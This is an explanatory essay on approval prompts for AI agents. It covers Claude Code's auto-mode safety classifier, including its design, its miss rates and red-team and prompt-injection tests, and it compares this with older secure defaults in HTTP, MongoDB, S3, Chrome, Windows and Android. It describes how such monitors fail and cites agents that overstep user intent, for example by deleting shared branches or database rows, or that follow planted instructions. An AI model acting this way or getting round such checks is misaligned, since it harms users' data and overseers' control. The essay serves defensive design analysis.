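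Felt and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, studied the prompt that Android then showed whenever someone installed an app. It listed the permissions the app wanted, and the user had to accept them all or cancel. In an online survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25, only 17% paid attention to the list when installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. A prompt gives little protection, even to a user who isn't tired, if nearly everyone must accept it to get what they want and few of them understand its wording.

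Prompts from agents tend to resemble the Android list more than a malware warning. They appear often, are usually harmless, and delay the result the user wants. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs in research and in products, and finds that most prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. Products use richer displays, such as a preview of the changes to a file, mostly for file edits and whole plans.

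Asking the user to approve a plan also reduces the number of questions. If a user approves "archive drafts older than a year, delete nothing", the host could let the archiving run and ask again only if the agent tried to delete something. The host would have to check each call against the plan, because the user approved only what the plan describes.

### A worked example: asking about 100 calls or 20

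This illustrative model uses detection rates from Anthropic's testers. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls in a session and one of them, at a random position, is dangerous. When the host prompts the user to approve that call, the user refuses it 17% of the time during the first 50 prompts and 5% of the time after that.

If the host asks about all 100 calls, the dangerous one is equally likely to fall in either half, so the user catches it

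½ × 17% + ½ × 5% = 11%

of the time. Now suppose the host asks about only 20 calls, because the tools behind the other 80 have hints that mark them as safe. Authors have wrongly marked 5% of dangerous calls as safe too, and these run without a prompt. The user sees the other 95% while still fresh, and catches

95% × 17% ≈ 16%.

The narrower rule lets some dangerous calls through without review but improves the chance of catching the rest. The balance between the two depends on what share of dangerous calls are falsely marked "safe".

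| Dangerous calls wrongly marked safe | Caught when the host asks about 20 calls | Caught when it asks about all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 11% |
| 5% | 16% | 11% |
| 20% | 14% | 11% |
| 35% | 11% | 11% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 11% |

The two rules break even when about 35% of dangerous calls would escape a prompt because of a false marking. Yao and colleagues estimated that 5% of the destructive tools they had flagged would escape this way, or 11% or more when they included the ones their search had missed. At 11%, the narrower rule would still catch about 15% of the dangerous calls. These estimates are shares of tools rather than calls, but they fall below 35% by a fair margin.

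The narrower rule loses its advantage if attention doesn't decline. If testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands however many prompts they had seen, asking about everything would catch 13.6% and the narrower rule 12.9%. The model also depends on accurate hints for the tools behind 80 harmless calls, but many harmless tools in the registry have no hints. A host that applied the cautious default to those tools would ask far more than 20 times.

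Under either rule, the user approves more than four out of five dangerous calls. The earlier calculation of when a prompt is worthwhile assumed that the user always refuses an unwanted call. At a refusal rate of 13.6%, the harm would have to exceed the burden of about 3,500 prompts (nearly five hours at five seconds each) rather than 480. Prompting is still justified to prevent the loss of a customer database, but not the loss of a few notes.

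### How the classifier decides

Anthropic responded to this problem by replacing most prompts with an automated check by a classifier. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it may be overeager and go beyond what the user wanted, make an honest mistake about what an action affects, follow a planted instruction, or pursue a goal of its own. The designers tuned the classifier mainly for overeager behaviour and mistakes because they had real examples of both from inside the company.

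Not every call reaches the classifier. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code handles each action in this order:

1. It applies the user's own rules for allowing, asking or denying. Auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would let nearly any command skip the check.
2. It runs read-only actions and most edits to files in the project's folder, which a developer can review afterwards through version control.
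3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's written instructions for Claude. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also doesn't receive tool results, so text planted in a web page or file can't reach it directly. A separate check scans those results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

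The classifier uses this information to decide what an action would really do and whether the user authorized it. Its default rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on untrusted sources, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code project), and the agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

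`destructiveHint: true` would be accurate whether or not the user had asked for that deletion, while the classifier compares the specific call with the user's request.

### Two stages and their error rates

The classifier works in two stages to save time and money. The first stage is fast, gives a one-word answer and errs towards blocking. Calls that it passes run immediately, while the same model reviews flagged calls with step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision. The second stage can therefore allow harmless calls that the first stage flagged, but it can't catch a dangerous call that the first stage passed.

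Anthropic measured both stages in March 2026.

| Test set | What the percentage counts | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

For every 10,000 harmless calls, the reasoning stage would reduce the number wrongly blocked from about 850 to 40. But it also releases some dangerous calls that the fast stage had flagged. Anthropic accepted this because blocking one harmless call in 12 would frustrate users, who might then turn the check off.

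The 17% is imprecise because it represents about nine of 52 actions, with a standard 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged, so it omits any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses the designers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. They tried to fix this by rewording its instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

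The classifier now runs on a newer model by default, so its error rates may differ. Later test results look better, though each test has limits. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing the classifier with synthetic attacks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response and reports that the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had withheld some of the attacks from Anthropic, so the improvement didn't come only from fixing attacks Anthropic had seen.

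Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm as serious as deleting rows from a live database, without an explicit request, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and if those who work on live systems prefer manual approval, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

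In another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the classifier's effect, because on average only 0.09% succeeded when those models ran without it. The difference was larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where 19% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.8% with auto-review. However, OpenAI explains that auto-review keeps the limits of Codex's sandbox in place, so the sandbox may have stopped some of the attacks. OpenAI has also updated auto-review since the test.

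### When the decision returns to a person

When the classifier blocks a call, Claude receives a reason, so a wrong block usually requires one retry rather than ending the session. The user can see the blocked action in a list and approve it for Claude to retry.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Anthropic's documentation says users can't change these limits. The limits guard against an agent that keeps attempting something the user wouldn't want, and against a classifier that lacks the information to approve legitimate work.

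Some calls go straight to a person. A user can write a rule that requires a prompt for a particular command, and auto mode honours it. A company can do the same for tools that connect to its outside services. The author of an MCP tool can also require a prompt by labelling the tool `requiresUserInteraction` in the protocol's `_meta` field. Claude Code then asks the user even if the user's own rules would allow the call.

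Unlike `destructiveHint`, which only describes the tool, that label specifies how the host should respond. Like any warning, it is safe to accept from an unknown server. But it is Anthropic's own label, so other hosts may ignore it. Putting it on every tool that changes anything would also bring back the stream of prompts that auto mode was meant to remove.

If the classifier can't reach a decision, for example because the check has timed out, Claude Code refuses the action. In runs without an interactive user, if repeated blocks reach the limit and the developer has arranged no other way to get approval, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude continues with the rest of the task. In March, Anthropic had described such a run as stopping altogether.

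### From an option to the default

Auto mode spread quickly after Anthropic launched it in March 2026 as a research preview that Team plan users had to turn on. Asking the user for approval first remained the default, which the company called safe but unsuited to starting a large task and walking away.

On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and users who access Claude through cloud providers still had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to review the change. In later versions, it became the default in interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation. On 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps within a week on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

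Most new Claude Code sessions therefore no longer start in the ask-first mode that was the default in March. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which its publisher checked against the software on 12 November, lists the exceptions. Manual mode, which asks before most actions, is still the default for scripted runs, agents built with Anthropic's toolkit, and organizations that use the configuration for US health-privacy law. If no one is available to answer during a scripted run, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the developer approved it in advance.

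Users who had already chosen another starting mode keep it, though Claude Code may ask once whether they want to switch. But according to Anthropic's documentation, a project's settings can override the user's choice in a terminal, so someone who opens a downloaded repository there should check which mode the session started in.

Not every company has gone as far. According to *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026), Codex still sent approval requests to the user by default in May 2026, and its automated reviewer was optional. Trębacz and colleagues nevertheless present that reviewer as a safer default for coding agents. They report that sessions using it stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions under manual approval.

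Productivity is part of auto mode's appeal. Anthropic reports that, among business customers who adopted it, users of the mode completed about 25% more code changes. Keen users may have been the first to switch, so the mode may account for only part of the difference.

For MCP servers, the new default weakens the link between hints and confirmation prompts. A search tool's developer no longer needs to set `readOnlyHint: true` to spare users a prompt for every search, because harmless calls normally run without a prompt in auto mode. This removes one of the few incentives to add hints. It also makes missing hints less disruptive, since a host with a competent classifier can treat an unmarked tool as suspect without asking the user to confirm each call.

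### Why high-stakes work needs more than a classifier

Anthropic's August announcement recommends that users of auto mode still review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, and the documentation states that the mode "does not guarantee safety". The March post describes the classifier as a large improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who read every prompt carefully.

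This advice is consistent with the studies of approval fatigue. They show that the average tester does worse than the classifier, but none of them measured how well an engineer checks a change to a database she is responsible for. She may know things the classifier has no access to, for instance that an oddly named table holds this month's payroll.

Errors also accumulate, even at a rate that is tolerable for routine work. Suppose an agent attempts ten seriously dangerous actions over a year and the classifier misses each with a probability of 17%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is 84%, or 69% at the 11% miss rate from the August study. The company can accept this risk if the actions only affect files in version control, but not if one of them could erase the only copy of its customer records.

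Errors are more likely when the user's request is unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed 81% of unsafe actions on deliberately ambiguous requests, though the paper says this figure is not comparable with the 17%. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) cautions that blocking a harmless action in the same test may be the right decision when the user's permission really is in doubt. Requests are often vague in ordinary work too, so users can reduce the risk by naming exactly what the agent may delete.

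A reviewer, human or automated, who sees only the text of a command may be unable to tell what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that the same command can have different effects in different projects, depending on the files there. Claude Code reduces this problem in one common case by checking for unsaved work before running a command that might discard it, and showing the classifier what it found.

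The most dangerous actions therefore need protection that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. A rule that denies a command applies in every mode, and credentials that don't permit deletion protect the data no matter who makes the mistake. A prohibition typed into the conversation is weaker, because it can work only while that message remains in the classifier's input.

If the work sometimes requires the dangerous action, a company can let the classifier handle routine calls and write a rule that always sends the few irreversible ones to a person. Someone who sees two prompts a day is more likely to read them than someone who sees 200. But the testers' 17% early in a session suggests that rarity alone isn't enough. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts also show whether the user could recover from the action. For `delete_note`, the prompt could name the note, state that no backup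 exists, and leave "cancel" as the easier choice.

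## Secure defaults in older systems and what carries over

Approval prompts leave the decision to whoever reads them. The makers of several older systems also had to choose between asking people and picking a safe behaviour for them. In most of the cases below, the maker changed the default after the old one caused problems.

| System | Old behaviour | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Web links (HTTP) | Links count as safe to follow, though some delete data | Same rule, so sites have to follow it or block software that relies on it |
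| MongoDB databases | Accept connections from anywhere, without a password | Accept connections only from the same machine (all versions from 2017) |
| Amazon S3 storage | The owner can make a new storage area public in one step | The owner must first remove a block (2023) |
| Chrome cookies | The browser sends unlabelled cookies with requests that other sites start | The browser withholds them from most such requests (2020) |
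| Windows | Programs get the user's full administrator rights | Windows asks first (2007), then asks less often (2009) |
| Android | The user accepts all of an app's permissions when installing it | The user answers when the app first needs one (2015) |

### Links that deleted data

HTTP has had a read-only label since the 1990s. A browser sends a GET request when someone follows a link, and usually a POST request when someone submits a form that changes something. The *Safe Methods* section of the HTTP/1.0 specification (RFC 1945) states that GET "should never have the significance of taking an action other than retrieval". Software can then fetch links freely and warn users only about other requests.

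The weakness was that every ordinary link sends GET, so a developer who didn't think about it marked the link as safe by default. To send POST instead, the developer had to use a form or some JavaScript.

In May 2005, customers of Backpack, an online organiser, reported that their pages were "disappearing". Google had just released Web Accelerator, which sped up browsing by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked on them. *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on Signal v. Noise, the blog of Backpack's maker, 37signals, explains that the accelerator was following links such as "delete this". A JavaScript confirmation prompt ("Are you sure?") didn't help, because it ran only when a person clicked, and the accelerator requested the address directly. Simon Willison's *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* (2005), published the same day, makes the same point.

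Nobody seems to have counted the losses. One commenter on the blog said his company's database had lost important sales leads, while another tested pages with delete links and lost nothing. Commenters also disagreed about which links the accelerator fetched.

Developers also disagreed about who was to blame. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals pointed out that the later HTTP standard said only that GET "SHOULD NOT" take actions, which allows exceptions for good reasons. Many developers thought a login was a good reason because search engine crawlers couldn't get past it. Others replied that a site that deletes data on GET is broken. They were right about the standard, but users who had no say in how developers interpreted it still lost data.

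Sites had to make the repair themselves. 37signals added code to refuse the accelerator's advance requests, and Hansson called for a recall in dhh.dk's *Google's Accelerator in need of a recall*. The accelerator later came back with the same behaviour, according to Bicking's *Google at it again*. Mozilla, by contrast, had fetched links in advance only where a site had opted in, as Bicking notes in *Breaking the Web We Have*.

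The wrong labels had gone unnoticed for years because the pages were behind logins. On a public page, a search engine would soon have exposed the mistake by following a delete link, but behind a login nothing tested the label until a program ran with the user's own access. Read-only hints on MCP tools are in a similar position today, because few hosts skip a prompt when a tool is marked read-only. If many hosts started doing so at once, they might expose wrong hints that had accumulated without doing harm.

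HTTP's designers have since worked to make accurate labels easier to use. Some searches are too complex to fit in a web address, so developers send them by POST, which doesn't indicate to other software whether they change data. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft standard, defines a new kind of request for these searches that is explicitly safe and idempotent, so software can retry it automatically. This resembles splitting a general `run_query` tool into one tool for reading and another for writing.

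### Databases open to the internet

Early versions of the database program MongoDB accepted connections from any network address and didn't require a password. That was convenient for a developer trying it out on a laptop, but on a rented cloud server it let anyone on the internet read or delete the data.

In 2015, Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, found nearly 30,000 MongoDB installations without access control that together exposed 595.2 terabytes of data. Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid!* reports that a user raised the problem in February 2012 and that the default settings took a little over two years to change. About 40% of the exposed installations ran a very old version, so changes to newer versions could not have helped them.

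By December 2015 the number had grown to at least 35,000, and the most common version among them was a recent one. Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* concludes that many people were changing the safe default. Some probably were, but others may never have had it. According to MongoDB's manual, only the company's packages for common Linux systems had the local-only setting before version 3.6, so people who installed the same version another way still got the open one.

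Around the end of 2016, attackers wiped more than 33,000 of these MongoDB databases within weeks and left ransom notes, according to SecurityWeek's *MongoDB Tightens Security Amid New Database Attacks*. In 2017 MongoDB made the local-only default universal. Under the design in its *Bind to localhost by default* (2017), if the owner hasn't chosen an address, the server displays a warning at startup that it isn't accepting outside connections, with instructions for changing that. The owner can open it to one address or, with a separate switch, to all of them.

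After the change, administrators whose other machines needed the database found that connections failed until they edited the configuration. Some may respond by removing the protection entirely, and *Database security and defaults* cites a user asking why the local-only address "does not work" when the open one does. It also describes a stricter choice by RavenDB, another database, which won't start a production server unless it requires a login. MongoDB did not add that requirement. Its technology chief said that if someone turns on networking without a login, "we can't help you at that point" (quoted by Ottenheimer in *New MongoDB 3.6 Security Features*).

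The problem is now much smaller, though it hasn't gone away. SecurityWeek's *Over 1,400 MongoDB Databases Ransacked by Threat Actor* reports that Flare, a security firm, recently counted 3,100 unprotected databases among more than 200,000 that anyone could find online. That is about 90% below Shodan's figure from December 2015. The two firms may have counted differently, and the attacks must have frightened some owners into adding passwords, so the new default can't account for the whole drop.

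MCP servers are repeating the early part of this history. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 91.8% of the internet-facing MCP servers it assessed had no authentication. It attributes this to the standard setup command, which produces an open server unless the developer adds a login. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a wider census, puts unauthenticated exposure at 6.8% after correcting for scanner errors. The two figures aren't comparable because they describe different populations, but both studies recommend safer defaults in the software developers use to build servers.

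Some open servers are harmless, such as one that only searches public documentation. But if an open server offers `delete_note`, an attacker can call the tool directly, without going through a host, so hints and approval prompts would not prevent the deletion.

### Public storage on Amazon S3

Amazon S3 is a cloud storage service that keeps files in containers called buckets. Buckets have always been private by default, but an owner could make one public with a single wrong setting, and such mistakes led to many large leaks. In 2018 Amazon added a setting that blocks public access even if other settings allow it. For years owners had to turn it on themselves, at least when creating buckets from a program.

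AWS then made the block automatic for new buckets. It announced the change in December 2022, began applying it on 5 April 2023 and had covered every region by the end of that month, according to AWS (2023). Under the new default, the service blocks any attempt to give the public access. According to AWS's *Heads-Up*, an owner who wants a public bucket has to create it and then remove the block in a separate step, which needs its own permission. AWS (2022) warned that the few applications that relied on public buckets might need updated scripts.

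The measured effect was modest. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) examined thousands of the monitoring company's customers. The share of S3 buckets covered by a public access block rose from 73% to 79% in a year, but the share that were public barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.48%. On Microsoft's Azure, which began blocking public access on new storage accounts in November 2023, the public share fell from 5% to 2.6%.

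Datadog calls such defaults "extremely powerful", which fits the Azure figures better than the S3 ones. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) points out that the new S3 default doesn't cover buckets from before April 2023. That is one likely reason for the difference, since some of those buckets were public on purpose. The article also reports that adoption of the blocks was levelling off by 2025.

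People leave unsafe defaults in place just as readily. Azure automatically creates long-lived access keys for one of its AI services, and 97% of Azure organisations keep this default, according to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026).

### Cookies without a label

Chrome's change to cookies is the closest precedent for a missing hint, because it also dealt with an optional label that a developer had left out. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser, often to keep someone logged in. Chrome used to send a site its cookies with every request, even one started by a different site. A malicious page could therefore submit a transfer form to a user's bank with the user's login attached. Redmondmag's *SameSite Cookie Changes Rolled Back Until Summer* (2020) identifies this attack, cross-site request forgery, as the reason for the change.

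Developers could already prevent cross-site request forgery by adding a label called `SameSite` to the cookie. In 2020 Chrome began treating a missing label as `SameSite=Lax`, without asking the user. The browser still sends such a cookie when the user follows a link to the site, but generally withholds it when another site submits a form there. Developers who need the old behaviour must write `SameSite=None` and use an encrypted connection.

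`Lax` relies on HTTP's older label for GET as a safe method. The browser still sends the cookie when a link from another site opens a page, so a site that deletes data in response to GET remains exposed to malicious links.

The change could break logins and other features that pass between sites, so Chrome's developers introduced it slowly. Chromium's *SameSite Updates* gives the dates:

- In October 2019, half the users of the early test versions received it.
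- From the week of 17 February 2020, a limited group of ordinary users did, and the group grew in March.
- On 3 April, Chromium withdrew the change for ordinary users.
- On 14 July the rollout resumed, and on 11 August its target became 100% of users.

Chromium withdrew the new default early in the COVID-19 pandemic to keep websites that provided essential services stable, according to *Resuming SameSite Cookie Changes in July* (2020). It had been watching for breakage and contacting individual sites, as *Temporarily rolling back SameSite Cookie Changes* (2020) describes. These steps were meant to protect sites during the rollout, but the published dates don't show how many attacks the new default stopped.

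Chromium also made two exceptions, which it described as temporary. It still sent unlabelled cookies less than two minutes old with some forms submitted from other sites, which kept certain login systems working. It also let companies restore the old rule for a list of named sites, which it recommended, or for every site, which it discouraged.

### Administrator prompts in Windows

Most home users of Windows XP worked with full administrator rights, so any program they ran could change the whole system. Windows Vista, released to consumers in January 2007, introduced User Account Control. Under it, programs started with limited rights, and Windows dimmed the screen and asked the user before granting more.

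Users complained about how often Windows prompted them to approve administrator rights. Many older programs expected these rights without needing them, and some of Windows' own settings also triggered prompts. The prompts pushed software makers to rewrite their programs, and Microsoft's usage data showed that the number of programs causing prompts fell sharply over the following year. This is some of the best evidence that prompts can change what developers do, but nearly every maker of desktop software had customers on Windows. The author of an MCP tool has much less reason to expect that users will see a prompt.

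Windows 7, released in October 2009, prompted users less often. By default, many of Microsoft's own components could gain administrator rights without a prompt. Before the release, the bloggers Long Zheng and Rafael Rivera showed that a program could turn the prompts off with simulated keystrokes, because changing that setting didn't trigger a prompt. Microsoft fixed this, but the developer Leo Davidson then showed that a program could gain administrator rights through one of the exempt components. Microsoft kept the exemption and maintained that the prompts were never meant as a firm security barrier. Users could still select the stricter behaviour.

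Windows exempted a component because Microsoft had written it, but that was little evidence of who was controlling it at the time. An accurate label on a tool such as `fetch_page` has the same weakness, because the agent may be following a planted instruction when it calls the tool.

### Android permissions at first use

Older versions of Android asked users to accept a whole list of permissions when installing an app, and few users read it. Android 6, released in 2015, began asking for the more sensitive permissions when an app first needs them. For example, a messaging app asks for camera access when the user tries to take a picture, and refusing blocks the camera but leaves the app installed.

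Much of the burden fell on developers, because their apps had to keep working after a refusal. Google let them switch gradually. An app written for an older version of Android kept the installation list until its developer updated it for the new system. Chromium later did the same with cookies inside Android apps, applying the new rule only to apps updated for Android 12.

An agent's host can copy Android's timing, and most approval prompts already appear when the model tries to use a tool. Android also normally remembered an approval for later uses, which is harder to copy because it works tolerably for a camera but not for `delete_note`. Android 11 added an option to allow access to the camera, microphone or location only once, and it stops an app from asking again after the user has refused twice. Hosts could apply the same limit on repeated requests to an agent that keeps proposing the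 same unwanted call.

Android also never asks users to approve ordinary internet access. An app with permission to read a user's contacts can therefore send them anywhere, which combines two parts of the lethal trifecta.

### Who enforces the default

The new defaults for databases, storage and cookies took effect because software applied them directly. S3 blocks public access to a bucket even if its owner hasn't read the documentation, and Chrome withholds the cookie even if the site's developer expected it to be sent. Software didn't enforce HTTP's rule about GET, so the rule worked only if developers followed it.

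MCP's defaults are closer to HTTP's rule, because they take effect only if a host's developers write code to apply them. The official libraries could help by providing a function that returns the value of every hint, with defaults filled in where needed.

A host can fully enforce only whether it forwards a call. This lesson therefore carries over well to missing hints, but it helps much less with false ones, because once the host forwards a call, it can't stop a tool that claims to be read-only from writing.

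### Safe behaviour without a question

When a setting was missing, MongoDB and Chrome defaulted to more restrictive behavior. They did not prompt the user, so they did not depend on the user's attention. This is also closer than prompting to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing access by default.

A host could similarly keep unmarked tools out of the model's tool list until the user turns each one on. If the server runs on the user's machine, the host could run those tools in a sandbox. A service could give unknown agents read-only credentials. Each of these measures replaces many questions with one decision at setup.

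A partial refusal has to leave something useful working, which is difficult with tool calls. A page usually still loads without a cookie from another site, and a local database still serves programs on its own machine, but a refused tool call does nothing. Many MCP tools have no hints, so a host that hid every tool without them would hide many harmless search tools. Users might then turn the protection off, as some MongoDB users did when they opened their databases to every address.

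Services can often do better than hosts here, because they control what a call does. Railway, for example, delays deletions by 48 hours, so the agent can finish its work while the owner can still change their mind. A notes server could likewise move "old draft" to a bin instead of erasing it. Keeping deletions reversible in this way is probably the best substitute for a confirmation prompt.

### Exceptions that people can see

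Each of these systems needed a way to override its default, and the better ones kept the exceptions narrow. Removing the block on one S3 bucket does not affect the others. A developer who writes `SameSite=None` leaves a visible record of the choice in the site's code. Windows 7 exempted a whole class of components, and ordinary users could not easily see which ones.

In hosts that read hints, setting `readOnlyHint: true` is in effect a request to skip the approval prompt. The server's author makes this request, and the user usually never learns of it. A host could list the tools that run without a prompt and give the reason for each, such as "marked read-only by its author" or "you allowed this in June". Showing the hint in approval prompts wouldn't help, because these tools never trigger a prompt.

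Exceptions that users make should be narrow too. A setting that approves every call on the machine resembles the one that opens MongoDB to all addresses. An end date also helps, because a saved approval can stay in effect after the user has forgotten giving it. Chromium planned from the start to remove its two-minute exception.

### Changing a default in stages

Suppose a popular host now runs every tool without asking, and its developers want it to ask users before running tools that have no safety annotations. If they made this change for everyone at once, unattended jobs would fail and users would get a large number of prompts.

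Chrome's rollout suggests a more gradual approach. The host could first record which calls would have triggered a prompt, without showing any. Server authors could use those records to add the missing hints. The host's developers could then turn prompts on for a small share of users and watch for problems. They would also need to be willing to roll back the change, as Chromium did in April 2020.

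The recording stage may show that the change would disrupt less than people fear. Datadog found that in 2024 only 32% of cloud machines enforced a safer method of obtaining login credentials, but 70% had used only that method over a two-week period. Many owners could therefore have enforced it without breaking anything.

The host could also apply the new rule only to newly installed servers, as AWS did with new buckets. This avoids breaking existing work, but the S3 figures show that old settings can stay in place for years. The servers a user installed first may also have the most access. The host could solve this by setting a date when the rule will apply to older servers too, if it announces the date early enough for authors to act.

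But no single host has Chrome's influence. Ignoring the cookie change would have broken a website for a large share of its visitors, whereas a tool's author who ignores one host's new rule may lose little as long as other hosts still run the tool without asking the user. The directories run by Anthropic and OpenAI have more leverage because they can reject a server whose hints are missing.

### Where the comparison fails

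A `SameSite` label is an instruction to the browser. If a bank sets `SameSite=Lax` on a cookie, Chrome enforces the restriction itself, so the label can't be false, though it can be a bad choice. The bank has a strong reason to choose well because a bad choice puts its own customers at risk.

`readOnlyHint: true` describes code that the host usually can't inspect. The server's author writes both the hint and the code, but someone else loses data if the two don't match. MongoDB and S3 aren't parallels either, because there the data's owner changes their own settings. Of the six cases, only HTTP's GET label has the same structure as a hint, because a website's developer uses it to describe the site's behaviour to software that can't check it. GET is also the case in which relying on the label destroyed data.

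Agents also leave less time for each decision. An administrator opens a database to the network once and can take an hour to decide, while an agent may call 50 tools in that hour with arguments that nobody saw in advance. A safe default can settle what happens to an unmarked tool before the agent starts, but it can't determine whether the user wants a particular note deleted.
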